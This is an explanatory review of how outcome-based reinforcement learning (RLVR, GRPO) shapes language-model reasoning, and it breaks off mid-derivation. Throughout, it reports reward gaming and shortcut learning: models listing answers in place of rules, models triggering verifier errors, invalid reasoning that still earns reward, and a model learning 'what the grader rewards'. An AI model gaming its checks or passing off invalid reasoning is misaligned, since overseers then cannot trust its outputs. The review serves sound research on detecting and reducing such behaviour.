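# Task diversity and the selection of correct reasoning under outcome rewards

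## Outcome rewards, written reasoning and shortcuts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes out a solution to an algebra problem, for example, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and an update to the model makes solutions with right answers more likely. Developers use RLVR chiefly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and nobody has to grade the working. A solution with the right final answer earns the reward whether every step in it is valid or it relies on a cruder rule that happens to give the same answer. One argument is that this stops mattering once the training problems are varied enough, since no crude rule would then succeed on all of them.

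*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language model training, introduced the name RLVR. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second model (the reward model) to predict which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program. It is now the basis of most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

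### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or fragments of words). Given a problem and the text written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes a solution by drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities, one after another, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem on different tries. The text before the final answer is the reasoning trace. The verifier is the program that decides whether the answer earns the reward. In mathematics, it typically extracts the answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with an answer key. In programming, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests.

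*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one large training run of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 new questions. The verifier scored all 512 solutions, and the model's parameters were then updated based on the scores. The run lasted 10,400 steps.

What remains is to turn the scores into an update. The run used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier, and which judges each solution against the model's other attempts at the same question. If a group of $G$ solutions earns the rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

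$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model produces four solutions and only the first has the right answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the first solution, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three, with a weight of 0.58. If three of the four answers were right, each right solution would have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A right solution therefore gets more weight when right solutions are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update. GRPO also limits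 how far one update can move the probability of a sample, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

All tokens in a solution share the same advantage, so if a solution contains a false step but still reaches the right answer, the update makes the false step more likely, along with the correct ones.

To measure progress, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way of estimating it. From $n$ samples of which $c$ are right, one computes

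$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and averages over the problems. With one right solution in four, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%. The gap between small and large k can be wide: their code model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with a hundred. As a measure of reasoning pass@k has an obvious weakness, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, press hard: a right answer counts however the model reached it, and with many samples some right answers will come from bad reasoning. They propose a stricter count that also requires a correct trace.

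### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried both with GRPO. In the process version, a second model scores each step, the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. For example, if the three steps of a solution have normalized scores of +1, +1 and −2, their tokens have advantages of 0, −1 and −2, so training discourages the faulty third step most strongly. An outcome reward would have given the tokens in all three steps the same advantage.

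Process rewards are hard to compute automatically because they require a score for each reasoning step. A program can check a final answer by comparing two numbers, but it usually cannot check whether a sentence of informal mathematics follows from the one before. Someone has to label the steps by hand, or a model has to be trained to imitate the labels, and such a model makes errors of its own. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but reliable when the verifier is reliable, and learned process rewards as dense but vulnerable to bias and to exploitation by the policy being trained.

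### What a shortcut is

People who assemble training problems usually want the model to learn a particular method. This method, called the intended procedure, gives the right answer on every instance for a valid reason. A shortcut is a policy that earns the reward on the training problems without carrying out the intended procedure.

Suppose a model is trained on short word problems. In one, a baker has 12 rolls and sells 5, and the question is how many remain. In another, Ana had 5 stamps, now has 12, and the question is how many she acquired. The intended procedure is to work out from the story what happened to the quantity and then do the matching arithmetic. But the answer is 7 both times, and if the rest of the set is similar, a model could earn full reward on every problem by just subtracting the smaller number from the larger. Ten thousand more problems about selling rolls and acquiring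 stamps would not separate this shortcut from the intended procedure, because both give the same answer to each. A problem in which the baker has 12 rolls and bakes 5 more would, since the intended procedure gives 17 and the shortcut still gives 7. A problem like this, on which a given shortcut and the intended procedure earn different rewards, is a distinguishing problem.

Such shortcuts also occur in real training. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models must give a general rule for sorting examples into classes. The checker tests only whether the examples end up in the right class. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the class of each example instead of giving a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

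A model could fill its written reasoning with sensible remarks about rolls and customers but get its answer by blind subtraction. It could also do the correct calculation and describe it badly. A right answer, a valid internal procedure and a valid written explanation are therefore separate, and whether the text reflects the underlying computation is a further question. An outcome reward tests only the answer. A solution that earns the reward despite invalid reasoning is called a false positive. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way for the automatic grading of mathematics. The verifier may be working perfectly when it accepts such a solution. As Gupta and Joshi point out, whether it has made an error depends on what its designer meant to reward.

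### From school arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade school word problems with whole-number answers. For the outcome-based model, they started from a language model with five worked examples in its prompt, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, kept those with the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For the process-based model, they trained the same language model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. At test time, both models answered by majority vote over 96 samples.

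The outcome-based and process-based models had similar error rates on final answers, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found mistakes in the steps of 19.8% of the outcome-based model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-based model's.

These percentages are rough because they average over annotators who often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both annotators marked, the rate was 7.9% for the outcome-based model and 4.8% for the other. Counting any mistake that either marked, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The outcome-based model did worse both ways, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. It is less clear that the outcome reward caused the difference. When Uesato and colleagues further trained the model that had imitated human solutions, using final answers alone, its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%,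 and its rate of faulty reasoning moved only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is well within the noise. Much of the original gap may exist because one model had learned from human solutions and the other had seen only five.

A faulty trace does not always mean that the model took a shortcut, either. Their example is a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model did the right multiplications, 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, and reached the correct answer of 12, but it wrote in its explanation that "there are 2 days in a day".

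In contrast to their headline figures, another result from Uesato and colleagues shows that information about outcomes alone can, in some conditions, produce a reward model that tracks the quality of reasoning. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, only whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human labels of step correctness 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Training with this reward model instead of the answer check reduced the rate of faulty reasoning behind right answers from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that the result may depend on the domain, since in school mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

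The next year Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, with about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained reward models and used them to pick the best of many sampled solutions, without doing reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, the process-trained reward model picked a right solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained one 63.8%. In a smaller, controlled experiment, they gave each solution a single label from their best step-scoring model instead of from the answer key, and the outcome-trained reward model improved. They attribute the improvement to better labels for solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which would mean that these false positives had measurably harmed the reward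 model.

The DeepSeek-R1 work of 2025 made outcome rewards the standard, despite this evidence for process rewards. Guo and colleagues gave equal weight to a reward for right answers and a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the proper tags. They placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether for answers or for steps, because they had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. Pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The traces grew much longer, and the model increasingly reviewed its own steps and tried alternatives without having been shown how.

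Later that year, another DeepSeek team described final-answer rewards as the conventional approach but objected that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning" (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). They report that models trained this way still frequently write proofs that are invalid or contradict themselves. To address this, they trained a model to grade whole proofs and used its grades as the reward.

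Reinforcement learning on final answers has produced models that reason well enough to do very well in competitions but sometimes reach right answers through invalid reasoning. When a shortcut and the intended procedure both earn full reward, the reward doesn't favor either, so something else must determine which one the model learns, possibly the choice of problems, how often guesses succeed, or tendencies from the model's earlier training.

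## The argument that varied problems favor correct computation

Adding a distinguishing problem to the training set breaks the tie between a shortcut and the intended procedure, because only the intended procedure earns the reward on it. The argument for varied problems extends this to every shortcut at once. It has four premises:

1. Right answers are hard to reach without valid reasoning. In other words, the guess rate (the probability of a right answer without valid reasoning) is low.
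2. On a varied enough set of problems, every shortcut fails somewhere.
3. The intended procedure is simpler than any patchwork of shortcuts that covers the whole set.
4. Training can find the intended procedure, and among policies that earn the same reward it prefers the simpler ones.

If all four hold, a reward for final answers selects the intended procedure, and nobody has to check the steps.

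Premise 2 rules out any single shortcut, since a policy that sometimes fails earns less than one that never does. Premise 3 is meant to exclude a policy that earns full reward by combining many shortcuts, using each where it works. Premise 1 matters because a policy can fail often and still earn substantial reward by luck, which reduces the difference in reward between sound and unsound solutions. Premise 4 matters in training because, even if the intended procedure is the best and simplest policy available, reward cannot make it more likely if it never appears in the solutions the model samples.

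A shortcut that gives one definite answer to each problem has an average reward of $1 - d$, where $d$ is the share of distinguishing problems in the training set. For a given $d$, the number of problems doesn't affect this average.

### Adding two numbers

Suppose a program writes addition problems with two three-digit numbers, drawing each digit at random from 0 to 9, so 047 is allowed. The intended procedure is column addition with carrying. A model could instead add each column, write down the last digit of each result and ignore the carries. For 352 + 416, both methods give 768. For 357 + 416, the right answer is 773 and the shortcut gives 763.

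The shortcut is right exactly when no column adds up to 10 or more. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 have a sum of 9 or less, so the shortcut is right on three-digit numbers with probability $0.55^3$, or about 17%. With ten-digit numbers the probability drops to $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25%, while carrying earns full reward at both lengths.

With GRPO, only the distinguishing problems train the model to carry. Suppose that two solutions in a group of four use a method that carries and two use one that doesn't. On a sum with a carry, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the solutions that carry have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. On a sum without a carry, all four solutions are right, so their advantages are 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

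A change in the dataset or the question can remove this pressure or weaken it:

| Numbers to add | Answer required | Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random digits each | Full sum | Ignore carries | 17% |
| Ten random digits each | Full sum | Ignore carries | 0.25% |
| Only pairs without a carry | Full sum | Ignore carries | 100% |
| Any | Last digit of the sum | Ignore carries | 100% |
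| Any | Whether the sum is odd or even | Flip a coin | 50% |

The carry-free sums are a case of narrow data. There are 166,375 of them with three-digit numbers, and a model could train on every one without ever being penalized for using the shortcut. Premise 2 therefore fails, though the designer can fix this by adding sums with carries. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known reinforcement learning example with the same structure, in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

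If a task asks only for the last digit of a sum, no choice of numbers can distinguish a model that does the full addition from one that adds only the last digits. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so carries never affect it. The shortcut is therefore as general as the intended procedure. It is also a valid way to find a last digit, but a designer who wanted to teach addition would end up with a model that cannot add.

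Asking whether the sum is odd or even makes the answer guessable. A coin flip is wrong on half the problems, so premise 2 holds for it, but premise 1 does not. Moving from three digits to ten cuts the reward for ignoring carries by a factor of about 66, and it leaves the coin flip at 50%. A botched calculation followed by a guess also earns the reward half the time. (The question has the other defect too, because the last digits alone settle whether a sum is odd or even.)

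For the full sum, a patchwork would still ignore carries but add a correction for each combination of columns that produce a carry. Three columns allow eight combinations and ten columns allow 1,024, whereas carrying is one rule for sums of any length. This makes premise 3 plausible for addition, at least if "simpler" means a shorter description. It doesn't show whether training prefers policies that are simple in this sense.

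Premise 4 can fail even here. Suppose a model always carries when it should but makes so many other mistakes that it gets each column right only half the time. It gets all three columns right on 12.5% of problems, while a model that ignores carries but makes no other mistakes does so on 17%. The break-even point is 55% accuracy per column, however long the numbers are. Random digits don't help a model below that point, because carrying correctly earns it less reward than ignoring carries without other mistakes would. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a similar result. If the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) is poor, correct intermediate steps may lead to right answers too rarely for RLVR to learn even very simple combinations of steps.

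If all four premises hold, they support a conclusion about the policy, meaning the computation that gets from the problem to the answer. The written trace may still be false, since a model can calculate correctly and describe the calculation badly. As the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) indicates, outcome rewards do not guarantee that a reader can verify the answer from the trace or that the trace helped produce it.

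### Earlier versions in robotics and theory

The idea is older than reasoning models. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a policy to turn the faces of a cube with a robot hand. Existing software worked out the solution, and the policy had to carry out the moves. The policy learned entirely in simulation and then had to control a real hand, whose physics no simulation matched exactly. So the team varied friction, gravity, the size of objects and much else. Training began with a single simulated environment. The program widened a parameter's range whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when performance there fell too low.

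"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" hypothesizes that if the range of environments is large enough, a network of finite capacity "cannot memorize a special-purpose solution per environment". A network with some form of memory would instead learn to adjust to whatever environment it was in. This argument is close to premises 2 and 3, but it relies on limited capacity where the version above relies on simplicity. The policy did transfer to the real hand, and the paper reports clear signs that it adapted during use. But the goal was a working hand, so any policy that coped with all the environments would have been enough. Someone who wants one particular method of reasoning needs more than a policy that succeeds in every environment.

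*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) puts the pull toward general methods in a small formula. Suppose that an environment comes in $N$ different instances, each of which requires its own policy. Training has a total budget of $P$, measured in bits of optimization. It can spend $f(x)$ of this on a general ability to search for good actions, which is then worth $x$ on every instance. It has to divide the rest among the instances, so each one receives

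$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

More general ability is worth adding as long as each extra unit uses less than $N$ units of the budget. A unit that uses 50 is not worth adding with ten instances, but it is well worth adding with a thousand. The formula assumes that the budget needed for general ability does not depend on $N$, and the paper calls it a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

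The paper also argues that variety is not always necessary. The list of turns that solves one long maze can be longer than a method for solving any maze. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might find the general method from a single maze. Premise 3 could then account for much of the effect that people usually attribute to premise 2. But the paper warns that training methods that improve a model by small local changes may fail to reach a given algorithm, which raises doubt about premise 4.

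In its best-known example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward for reaching a door. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward unless the agent meets a blue door or a red object that isn't a door. Training in more mazes with different walls would improve the agent's ability to find its way, but it wouldn't determine which of the two goals the agent learns. The formula likewise favors an ability to search without specifying what the agent will search for.

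A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) comes closer to a proof that variety forces real competence. It applies to agents that pursue goals in a fully observable environment. If such an agent performs within a set bound of the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of the environment. The theorem starts from an agent that already does well, so it has no counterpart to premise 4. It also shows only that the agent's policy encodes enough information to simulate the environment, not that the agent consults a simulation when it acts. The argument about reasoning needs the corresponding stronger claim.

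### Reliance on the argument in language model training

Developers of reasoning models have relied on parts of the argument, usually without stating all of it. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes closest to stating it in full. Its team found in preliminary experiments that the quality and diversity of the training problems were critical. They say a well-built set guards against "overfitting to superficial patterns", which restates premise 2. They collected problems from science, competitions and general reasoning, and tagged them by subject to keep the mix balanced.

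They took separate steps to make premise 1 true, rather than expecting variety to deal with lucky guesses. They excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. They then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining general questions without any written reasoning, and dropped a question if any of eight guesses was right. Eight random guesses about whether a sum is odd or even would include a right one 99.6% of the time, so the filter would remove almost all such questions. It would also remove sums that the model can do without writing anything down, because it cannot distinguish a guess from an unwritten calculation.

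Wen and colleagues state the division of labor between humans and RLVR most directly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO makes valid written reasoning more likely on the training problems. In their ideal scenario, valid reasoning almost always leads to a right answer and invalid reasoning almost never does. The human's role would then be to prepare "a comprehensive and diverse set of questions and answers", and RLVR would do the rest. In this scenario, though, good pretraining has already made premise 1 true before the varied problems are used. They concede that real models often fall short of the ideal and first need some training on examples of proper reasoning, and that RLVR may reinforce a pretraining bias that happens to give right answers. Their proof also doesn't guarantee that valid reasoning on the training problems will carry over to new ones, which is partly why they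 call for comprehensive and diverse datasets.

In the conclusion of *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that the key to unlocking it is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They do not include variety in this list. Hard questions can support premise 1, because their answers are often hard to guess, but the Kimi team observed that some complex problems have simple answers that a model can easily guess.

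Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader case for variety in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel asked why companies build so many separate training environments if models can learn on the fly. Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said the goal is to get models to generalize, not to teach them every possible skill. He compared this with the step from GPT-1, an early language model trained on a narrow range of literary text, to GPT-2, trained on a wide sample of the internet. He said only the wider training produced generalization, and he expects the same as reinforcement learning moves from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. His claim is about what models will be able to do, so it supports the argument about reasoning only if the policies that generalize also reason validly.

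### The opposing case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, start from the opposite assumption about the training data. They suppose that a shortcut already predicts the reward so well that the real reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training on outcomes then favors the shortcut. They also derive a lower bound on the error of a model that has learned it:

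$$\text{error} \geq (1 - \eta)\,\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of problems in the wider world on which the shortcut still works, and $\delta$ is the smallest average loss on the others. If a model trained on carry-free sums learns to ignore carries, $\eta$ is 17% on random three-digit sums. The model gets the rest wrong, so its error rate is 83%, no matter how many carry-free sums it trained on.

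All of this is consistent with the argument for variety. Both sides agree that more carry-free sums would not help and that sums with carries might. They disagree about whether real training sets are more like the carry-free sums or the random ones, and a theorem cannot settle that if the answer is one of its assumptions.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model rewrote 472 problems from MATH under altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with outcome supervision solved 79.2% of the originals and 43.6% of the altered versions. With process supervision, it solved 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. However, Chen and colleagues count the ordinary order of operations as the shortcut, and it is the correct procedure for ordinary problems. The drop shows that the outcome-trained models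 had trouble setting aside a familiar rule when told to, but it is weak evidence that they solve ordinary problems by unsound means.

Another objection is that even if training on varied problems favors general policies, it may not favor correct reasoning. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, greater variety helps whichever pattern of thought transfers best between environments. That pattern could be careful reasoning, but it could also be working out what the grader rewards.

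## How a reward for right answers acts on valid and invalid reasoning

Three numbers give a first estimate of how an outcome reward acts on reasoning. For a given problem, let $p$ be the share of the model's sampled solutions that reason validly, $a$ the probability that a valid solution has the right answer, and $b$ the probability that an invalid one does. So $b$ is the guess rate, and premise 1 of the argument for varied problems is that $b$ is low. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the mean reward is

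$$\mu = pa + (1-p)b$$

GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward before it divides by the standard deviation. On average, the subtraction leaves

$$\text{valid: } a - \mu = (1-p)(a-b) \qquad \text{invalid: } b - \mu = -p(a-b)$$

Both signs depend only on whether $a$ is larger than $b$. If it is, the average update favors valid reasoning, even when valid solutions are rare.

Suppose 20% of solutions are valid ($p = 0.2$), and the answer is right in 90% of valid solutions ($a = 0.9$) and 5% of invalid ones ($b = 0.05$). The mean reward is 0.22, so the average advantage is 0.68 for valid solutions and −0.17 for invalid ones. About 18% of the rewarded solutions are invalid. If training raised $p$ to 50% without changing $a$ or $b$, that share would fall to about 5%.

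The update makes false positives more likely. Each has an advantage of 0.78, the same as a valid solution with the right answer. Invalid reasoning still has a negative advantage on average, because 19 in 20 invalid solutions reach a wrong answer and have an advantage of −0.22 each. The calculation therefore describes what happens to invalid reasoning as a whole only if making those wrong solutions less likely also makes the false positives less likely.

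### A theorem and a stricter measure

Wen and colleagues turned this calculation into a theorem about GRPO. Its main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that $a$ exceeds $b$. They believe this holds because pretraining gives a model strong logical habits. They also assume that each group of samples is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, valid solutions have a positive expected advantage and invalid ones a negative one, so $p$ rises. In the ideal case, where $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for valid solutions and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for invalid ones, or 2 and −0.5 when $p$ is 20%.

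They expect the gap between $a$ and $b$ to widen during training, but the theorem doesn't prove this. They suggest that human feedback or guidance from outside solutions may be needed where logical coherence fails because a pretraining bias happens to give right answers.

To test whether RLVR improves reasoning as well as answers, they used CoT-Pass@K, their stricter version of pass@k, in which $c$ counts only samples with both a right answer and a correct trace. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for the trace. A language model judged each trace three times, and they reported results under a lenient rule (at least one favorable verdict), a majority rule (at least two) and a strict rule (all three).

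They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with a version of it trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and then overtook it as the number of samples grew. Other researchers had taken this to mean that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every sample size up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, Math-500 and AMC23, where the base model needed only a few tries. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva, which has many physics problems, while its training had covered only mathematics with whole-number answers.

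One of their examples shows how bad reasoning can reach the right answer to a hard problem. The problem considers all rhombuses centered at the origin with their corners on a certain hyperbola, and asks for the largest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which should have given 960. But it also misplaced a point, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

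Wen and colleagues also repeated the training run and tracked its reasoning traces. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts, but slowly. They counted a training question as easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 tries. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO has little training signal left at that point, because a group with only right answers adds nothing to the update.

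### Selection among particular strategies

The theorem treats all invalid reasoning as one class with one success rate. But invalid solutions can follow different strategies, and training can reinforce one of them while suppressing the rest. A strategy that gives the right answer with probability $q$ has an average advantage of $q - \mu$ before normalization, so training reinforces it whenever $q$ is above the current mean $\mu$, even if valid reasoning succeeds more often.

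In the example above, the invalid 80% of solutions could consist of a shortcut that works half the time and a mass of reasoning that almost never works. The average guess rate is still 5%:

| Strategy | Share at start | Right answers | Advantage when the mean is 0.22 | Advantage when the mean is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 20% | 90% | +0.68 | +0.30 |
| Shortcut | 5% | 50% | +0.28 | −0.10 |
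| Other invalid reasoning | 75% | 2% | −0.20 | −0.58 |

At the start, the update favors the shortcut, although invalid reasoning as a whole becomes less common. As valid reasoning spreads, the mean rises, and once it passes 0.50, the same update pushes the shortcut down. In a simple model where each strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage, the shortcut peaks at about 6% of solutions and then declines. A shortcut that works 80% of the time would peak at about 11% if it started at 4%, with $b$ still at 5%. One that works 95% of the time would eventually replace valid reasoning that succeeds only 90% of the time. The update would never push this shortcut down, because the mean could not rise above 95%.

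Even if $a$ exceeds $b$ at the start, $b$ can overtake it, because the least successful invalid strategies disappear first, which raises the average success rate of those that remain. With the 95% shortcut, $b$ starts at 5% and climbs until it passes $a$, and then logical coherence no longer holds.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a model that excludes this problem. They compare GRPO to natural selection and study a verifier that makes random errors, accepting every incorrect solution with the same probability. No incorrect strategy can therefore be accepted more often than another. The counterpart of $a - b$ in their model is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Incorrect solutions die out if this difference is positive, with the errors only slowing learning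 down, and take over if it is negative. In training runs on Python problems with artificial verifier errors, the switch between these outcomes occurred where they predicted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examined systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger, and found that the verifier's initial error rate did not fully explain how training turned out.

There is some direct evidence that RLVR selects among strategies. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted solutions to arithmetic and competition problems into recurring patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. After RLVR, models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly changed. Their theoretical model converges on the pattern with the highest success rate and does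 not require that pattern to be valid. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of solutions that training updates reinforce or suppress together. These groups largely matched solution methods that a person would recognize. Huang, Xu and Li argue that GRPO and similar algorithms tend to concentrate on one strategy per question.

A strategy usually applies to many problems, and failing on one can make a model use it less on the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a model small enough that they could compute every answer's probability exactly. The model gave two-digit answers to 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many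 problems shared the same one.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training cut this to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the average after training was 16%. That average is unreliable because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, but with a learning rate three times as high, all ten ended well above where they started. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

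Li and colleagues explain the result by the same comparison with the mean. Training on one problem raises an answer's probability on other problems if the answer is rewarded, and lowers it otherwise. In their simplified analysis, an answer becomes more likely if the share of problems that reward it is above the model's mean reward, with each problem weighted mainly by how likely the model is to give the answer there. Since the mean rises during training, an answer can become more likely early on and less likely later. The analysis relies on uniformity assumptions that their own models violate, so it doesn't predict the exact threshold. But it does offer a mechanism by which varied problems could help, since training on a problem where a shortcut fails can weaken the shortcut even on problems where it works.

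Results from programming are consistent with the idea that isolated errors don't spread. An incomplete set of tests may accept a particular wrong program for a particular task. This error recurs whenever the task does, so it doesn't average out as random noise would. Even so, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the probability of rewarded but wrong programs stayed flat throughout training.

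### Flawed solutions in training runs

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check solutions from three other models for invalid steps. It found them in 20% to 40% of the solutions with right answers. They describe these false positives as stepping stones, common early in training and rarer once a model can solve problems properly.

Their evidence for this timing is indirect. They grouped problems by how often a model solved them, treated a low success rate as an early stage of learning, and found most of the flawed solutions among the rarely solved problems. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, accuracy rose while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

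If $a$ and $b$ were fixed, the flawed share should have fallen. It may have stayed level because training favored the more successful kinds of flawed reasoning, which would raise $b$. A known result that Li and colleagues use as their baseline suggests another explanation. The best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model gives less probability to unrewarded solutions, but keeps the relative probabilities of all the rewarded solutions to a question the same. If training reached that policy, the flawed share for each question would carry over from the starting model. The training run doesn't show which explanation is right.

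Ding and colleagues then trained a small model to find the first error in a solution and used it to penalize flawed reasoning. A right answer earned 1 if the reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and a wrong answer earned −1. The update still favors right answers with flawed reasoning when wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, because the group's mean reward is then below 0. In a group with two sound, two flawed and four wrong solutions, the mean is −0.25, so the update makes the flawed ones more likely. With four sound, two flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.25, so the update makes them less likely.

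On a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty improved accuracy and reduced the flawed share of right answers:

| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Flawed share without penalty | Flawed share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

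The same judge measured the shares of flawed solutions and labeled the error finder's training data, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's particular standards. A manual check of 20 right answers per model on each test also found fewer flawed solutions, with counts falling from 4 to 2, from 1 to 0 and from 10 to 7, but these numbers are small. The penalty had the least effect on the multiple-choice test, where guesses are often right.

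Training probably doesn't need to tolerate flawed solutions for as long as the default setting does. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 39.6 when the penalty began earlier, with only half as many sound solutions as wrong ones, compared with 36.8 under the default setting and 32.1 without any penalty. A preliminary trial that treated flawed solutions as wrong from the beginning also ended ahead of ordinary RLVR, though it improved more slowly at first. The form of the penalty mattered too. When Ding and colleagues instead rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out uncertain steps.

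### The Price equation

Valid reasoning and shortcuts are both traits that some solutions have and others lack, and one equation describes how training changes the frequency of any such trait. George Price published it in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for language models. Let $s$ be a solution's score for some trait, for example 1 if the reasoning is valid and 0 if not, and let $T$ be the average score. Let $\omega$ be the solution's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average is the old average of $\omega s$, and $\omega$ itself averages 1, so

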